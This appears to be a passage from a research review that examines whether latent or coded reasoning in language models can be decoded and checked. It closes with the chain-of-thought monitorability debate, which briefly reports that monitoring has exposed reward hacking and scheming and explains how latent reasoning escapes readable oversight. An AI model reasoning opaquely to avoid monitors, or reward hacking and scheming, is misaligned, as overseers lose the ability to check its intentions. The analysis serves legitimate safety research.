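The codebooks for the other tasks are smaller. A code carries 9 bits in the Keys-Finding Maze and 6 bits in the logic problems. The logic sentences follow a few fixed patterns, so 6 bits can encode more text there.

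### What the decoder learned

Su and colleagues don't report how accurately the decoder rebuilds text. Their training loss includes a reconstruction term, but they give neither its final value nor the share of tokens recovered. They also print the codes in their sample answers as numbers, without decoding them.

Even if the decoder reconstructed text perfectly, its output couldn't show whether the language model used a code in its usual sense, because the decoder has no access to the model's internal state. The decoder learned to recover real text from codes the encoder had made from it. When the language model answers a new question, it generates the codes itself, so there is no original text to recover, and the decoder can show only what such codes usually stood for in the training text.

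There is some reason to expect the two to agree. The language model learned to write the codes that the encoder would have assigned to a correct solution, and that training didn't reward it for using them differently. Reinforcement learning on final answers, which Su and colleagues didn't use, could change this because it would reward any use of the codes that led to a correct answer.

Fluent decoded text wouldn't prove that the decoding is accurate. *ReconSpan* (2026) describes language models that write text directly from a compressed sequence of latent tokens. By an automatic measure, the larger model's continuations were about as fluent as human text. They kept the topic, style and local grammar, but the exact content remained hard to recover.

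### Tests that would settle the claim

The simplest test is to encode solutions left out of the VQ-VAE's training data, decode them and count the errors. Numbers and operations should have their own score, since a decoder could get most words right and still miss every result. The test also needs a control in which the decoder gets the right question but the wrong codes. If the decoder recovers, for example, 60 percent of the tokens with the wrong codes and 65 percent with the right ones, most of the recovered text comes from the question.

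A researcher could test whether the model relies on its codes by replacing them with codes from another problem and letting the model continue. A more precise test would be to change one code so that the decoded text contains a different number, then check whether the answer changes to match. Mathematics problems are poorly suited to this because the sample answers repeat the whole calculation in words after the codes. ProntoQA would be better because nearly the entire trace is in codes.

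A researcher could also give the decoded text to a second model, without the question, and ask for the answer. If the second model succeeds, the text contains enough to solve the problem. But the decoder had the question as input and could leak parts of it into the text, so the researcher should also test the second model on text decoded from random codes.

A decoder could pass the first and last tests while the language model ignored its codes completely.

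### Codes made from pictures of text

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, released in June 2026 by Shuochen Chang and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, includes something close to the second-model test in its training method. They turn each written solution into an image and pass it through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents. The encoder turns an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which can hold up to 2,048 text tokens, into 256 vectors. A codebook of 10,000 entries then maps each vector to a code.

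The decoder gets only the codes, so a correct number in its text can't have come straight from the question. This makes its output better evidence of what the codes contain than the output of Token Assorted's decoder.

The language model learns to write codes in place of the whole trace, followed by the answer in words. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format. The decoder turns the model's codes into text, and a frozen copy of the original language model reads this text with the question. If the copy answers correctly, the model being trained earns another 0.25 points.

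The extra reward is a weak check on the text because the copy can see the question. The copy can probably solve many grade-school problems without help, so uninformative text will often earn the reward as long as it isn't misleading. On GSM8K, removing the reward lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 59.6 percent in one of the models. Chang and colleagues don't measure whether the reward made the decoded text more accurate.

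They call their method the first discrete latent reasoning framework, but Token Assorted, which they don't cite, trained language models to write discrete latent codes more than a year earlier. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, had also learned a codebook from short written hints, though their model blends the codebook's entries into continuous vectors when it answers. Render-of-Thought and other earlier methods also used images of written reasoning, but with continuous vectors. Turning such images into discrete codes and rewarding the model for what the codes decode to does seem new.

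### Accuracy against written reasoning

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems. Brackets give the average trace length in tokens or codes. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with much larger numbers in the problems.

| Benchmark | No trace | Written trace | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 83.1% (119.8) | 62.2% (6.5) |
| GSM-Hard | 9.2% | 52.3% (189.4) | 19.3% (7.0) |
| SVAMP | 69.4% | 82.9% (53.7) | 72.3% (3.8) |
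| MultiArith | 86.3% | 98.5% (57.6) | 97.8% (4.3) |
| Average | 48.1% | 79.2% (105.1) | 62.9% (5.4) |

The traces are almost 20 times shorter, and the model loses 16 points on average. Chang and colleagues mostly compare their scores with those of other latent methods, which are clearly lower.

The large loss on GSM-Hard fits the capacity argument. Each code is chosen from 10,000 and carries at most 13.3 bits, so seven codes carry at most about 93. A seven-digit number takes about 23 bits if it is unpredictable, so four such numbers would fill the trace. Accuracy with written traces also falls on these problems, but by a much smaller proportion.

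The comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, depends on model size and on reinforcement learning, which the models with written traces didn't get.

| Model | No trace | Written trace | Codes, before reinforcement learning | Codes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.8% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.4% | 55.8% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.5% | 69.4% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

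The fair comparison is between written traces and codes before reinforcement learning. The two score the same for the smallest model, but codes fall 20 points behind at 4 billion parameters and 30 at 8 billion. Larger models seem to use much more information from written steps than these codes can hold.

### What the codes decode to

Chang and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with six decoded examples. Five contain the right operations or at least the right result. For a question about sharing nine pizzas of ten slices between two people, the decoded text has 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, but describes the 45 slices as people at a party. In another, Eliza becomes Ethan. Such swaps are unsurprising because the decoder isn't given the question, and they don't affect the arithmetic.

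The sixth example, from GSM-Hard, is different because nothing in the decoded text leads to the model's answer. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and each year it grows 2,256,855 lemons that sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it takes before the tree makes money, and the model correctly answers one. But the decoded text multiplies the $90 planting cost by the price of a lemon to get $135, then multiplies that by 12.

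Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in reconstructing large numbers, and still conclude that the decoded text confirms the correct operations on every benchmark. But in this example the operation is wrong as well as the numbers. The codes may have held the right steps and been decoded incorrectly, or the model may have reached its answer without useful steps in the codes. We can't tell which from the decoded text.

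All six examples also end in correct answers. Examples with wrong answers would be the most useful to someone checking a model's work, because they would show whether the decoded text reveals the mistake. Chang and colleagues print none, and they don't say how often the decoded steps are right.

### Swapping latent states

Researchers have run some of the missing tests on Coconut, which feeds hidden states back in as input instead of generating codes. These states have no decoder, but they pose the same problem for a reader.

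In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with Coconut and, separately, with written steps. They then gave each model the latent states or written steps it had produced for a different question. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Written steps: own | Written steps: swapped | Latent states: own | Latent states: swapped |
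|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

(The first score for Llama 2 is identical to Qwen's and nearly twice its score with latent states, so it may be a copying error.)

Swapping the written steps reduced accuracy in two of the models to about the level of guessing among four options. Swapping the latent states hardly affected accuracy, though it changed 8 to 23 percent of individual answers. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues shifted the latent states in a direction that should have made the models comply with harmful requests. This worked in at most 10 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 58 percent when they shifted the representations of written steps.

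They conclude that latent states are placeholders and that Coconut encourages models to rely on shortcuts. To test the shortcut claim, they trained a model on MMLU questions whose correct answer was option C 75 percent of the time. Afterward, about 70 percent of its wrong answers on normal questions were C, up from about 30 percent. But they did not repeat the experiment with a model trained on written steps, which might have picked up the same habit.

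### Finding the right steps in latent states

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) got a more encouraging result on grade-school arithmetic. They studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, in versions of GPT-2 that generate six latent states before answering. A latent state has the same form as the vector that a model normally converts into its next word, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe could list the ten words each state came closest to producing.

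One of their questions is how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords and eight sudokus if each crossword takes 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 reach the top of Coconut's lists in that order.

A program searched all the lists for complete solutions like this one, working backwards from the answer. When it could take numbers from the question as given, it found a correct solution in the lists for 93 percent of Coconut's correct answers and 71 percent of CODI's. Even the best of five random solutions from other problems matched in only 7 and 2 percent of cases, so the length of the lists alone doesn't explain the matches.

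The method is less useful for checking a model's work than those figures suggest. Coconut solves only about a third of the problems, and when its answer was wrong, the program found a correct solution 36 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for CODI. The program also needs the correct solution in advance, so it can't identify what the model did instead. Its success rate with Coconut fell from 99 percent for two-step solutions to 38 percent for five-step ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think better methods would find more, since the program misses valid solutions that aren't on its list and numbers that take more than one token.

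They also stopped the models early and made them answer. In arithmetic, the models generally reached their final answer after half to two thirds of the latent states. In the logic problems, the models usually gave their final answer even with no latent states.

### How both results can hold

The two groups tested different tasks. For the swap experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained their models on ProntoQA, one of the logic datasets where latent states turned out to be unnecessary, and then tested them on exam questions. The models may have learned to ignore the latent states. Neither group swapped the states in arithmetic, where stopping early does change answers.

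A latent state can also contain the right number without affecting the answer. If the answer is already fixed at 70 by the fourth state, the fifth and sixth may still contain 70, but changing them would not change the answer. To connect the two findings, someone would have to replace the state that holds Carmen's 30 minutes with one that holds 50 and see whether the answer becomes 90.

The same difficulty applies to the decoder in Token Assorted, which could turn the codes for a ProntoQA problem into a flawless proof that the model never used. The maze models trained on swapped logs had already sometimes given correct answers after traces unrelated to the problem.

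### The dispute over readable reasoning

The best-known case for keeping reasoning in words is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper written by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several organizations and endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Korbak and his colleagues argue that much of the risk from advanced AI comes from its opacity, and that a model that thinks in human language gives developers a rare chance to see what it intends to do.

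Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. He lists four threats to monitoring: latent reasoning, drift away from legible English, and direct and indirect training pressure on the trace. In a summary of the paper, supporters describe monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence, even if such a system still reasoned in English.

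At OpenAI, Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also planned to report how easily others can monitor a model's reasoning and how well the model can control what it writes there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish such evaluations. The Forum says monitoring has already exposed reward hacking and scheming, but calls it one layer of defense among several.

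None of these commitments rules out latent reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants companies to report how much of it their architectures allow, measured by "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Token Assorted* has 32 layers, so 16 codes would give it about 500 extra layers of computation before its first word. How much of that counts as opaque depends on how far one trusts the decoder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presented at ICML in 2026, audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them published all four of the indicators it proposes.

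One argument for latent reasoning is that writing out a trace takes computation, much of which Su and colleagues attribute to connecting words. Other researchers see turning every intermediate state into a word as a bottleneck, since a vector can hold more information than a word. Written reasoning also isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge despite their criticism of Coconut. On this view, readers lose less than it seems when a model stops writing out its reasoning.

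*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy think tank IAPS, treats keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers did it, but a company that did it alone could lose to cheaper competitors. IAPS calls the net cost to the developer the "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is unknown. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the researchers behind the policy proposals is undecided about them, partly because they might backfire. Participants in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of latent reasoning (nicknamed "neuralese"), disagree about whether companies should give it up altogether or promise to keep their models sufficiently monitorable by whatever means.

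With the methods here, developers seem to give up little by keeping the whole trace in words. Token Assorted saves only 10 to 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics. Chang and colleagues achieve a 20-fold saving, but their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models lose so much accuracy that written traces would often be worth the extra tokens. A method that matched that saving without losing accuracy would give developers a much stronger reason to stop keeping traces in words.

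Written traces can mislead, but that doesn't make latent codes any safer. Anyone can test a written trace by changing a number in one step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. To run the same test on codes, the reader first has to trust the decoder.
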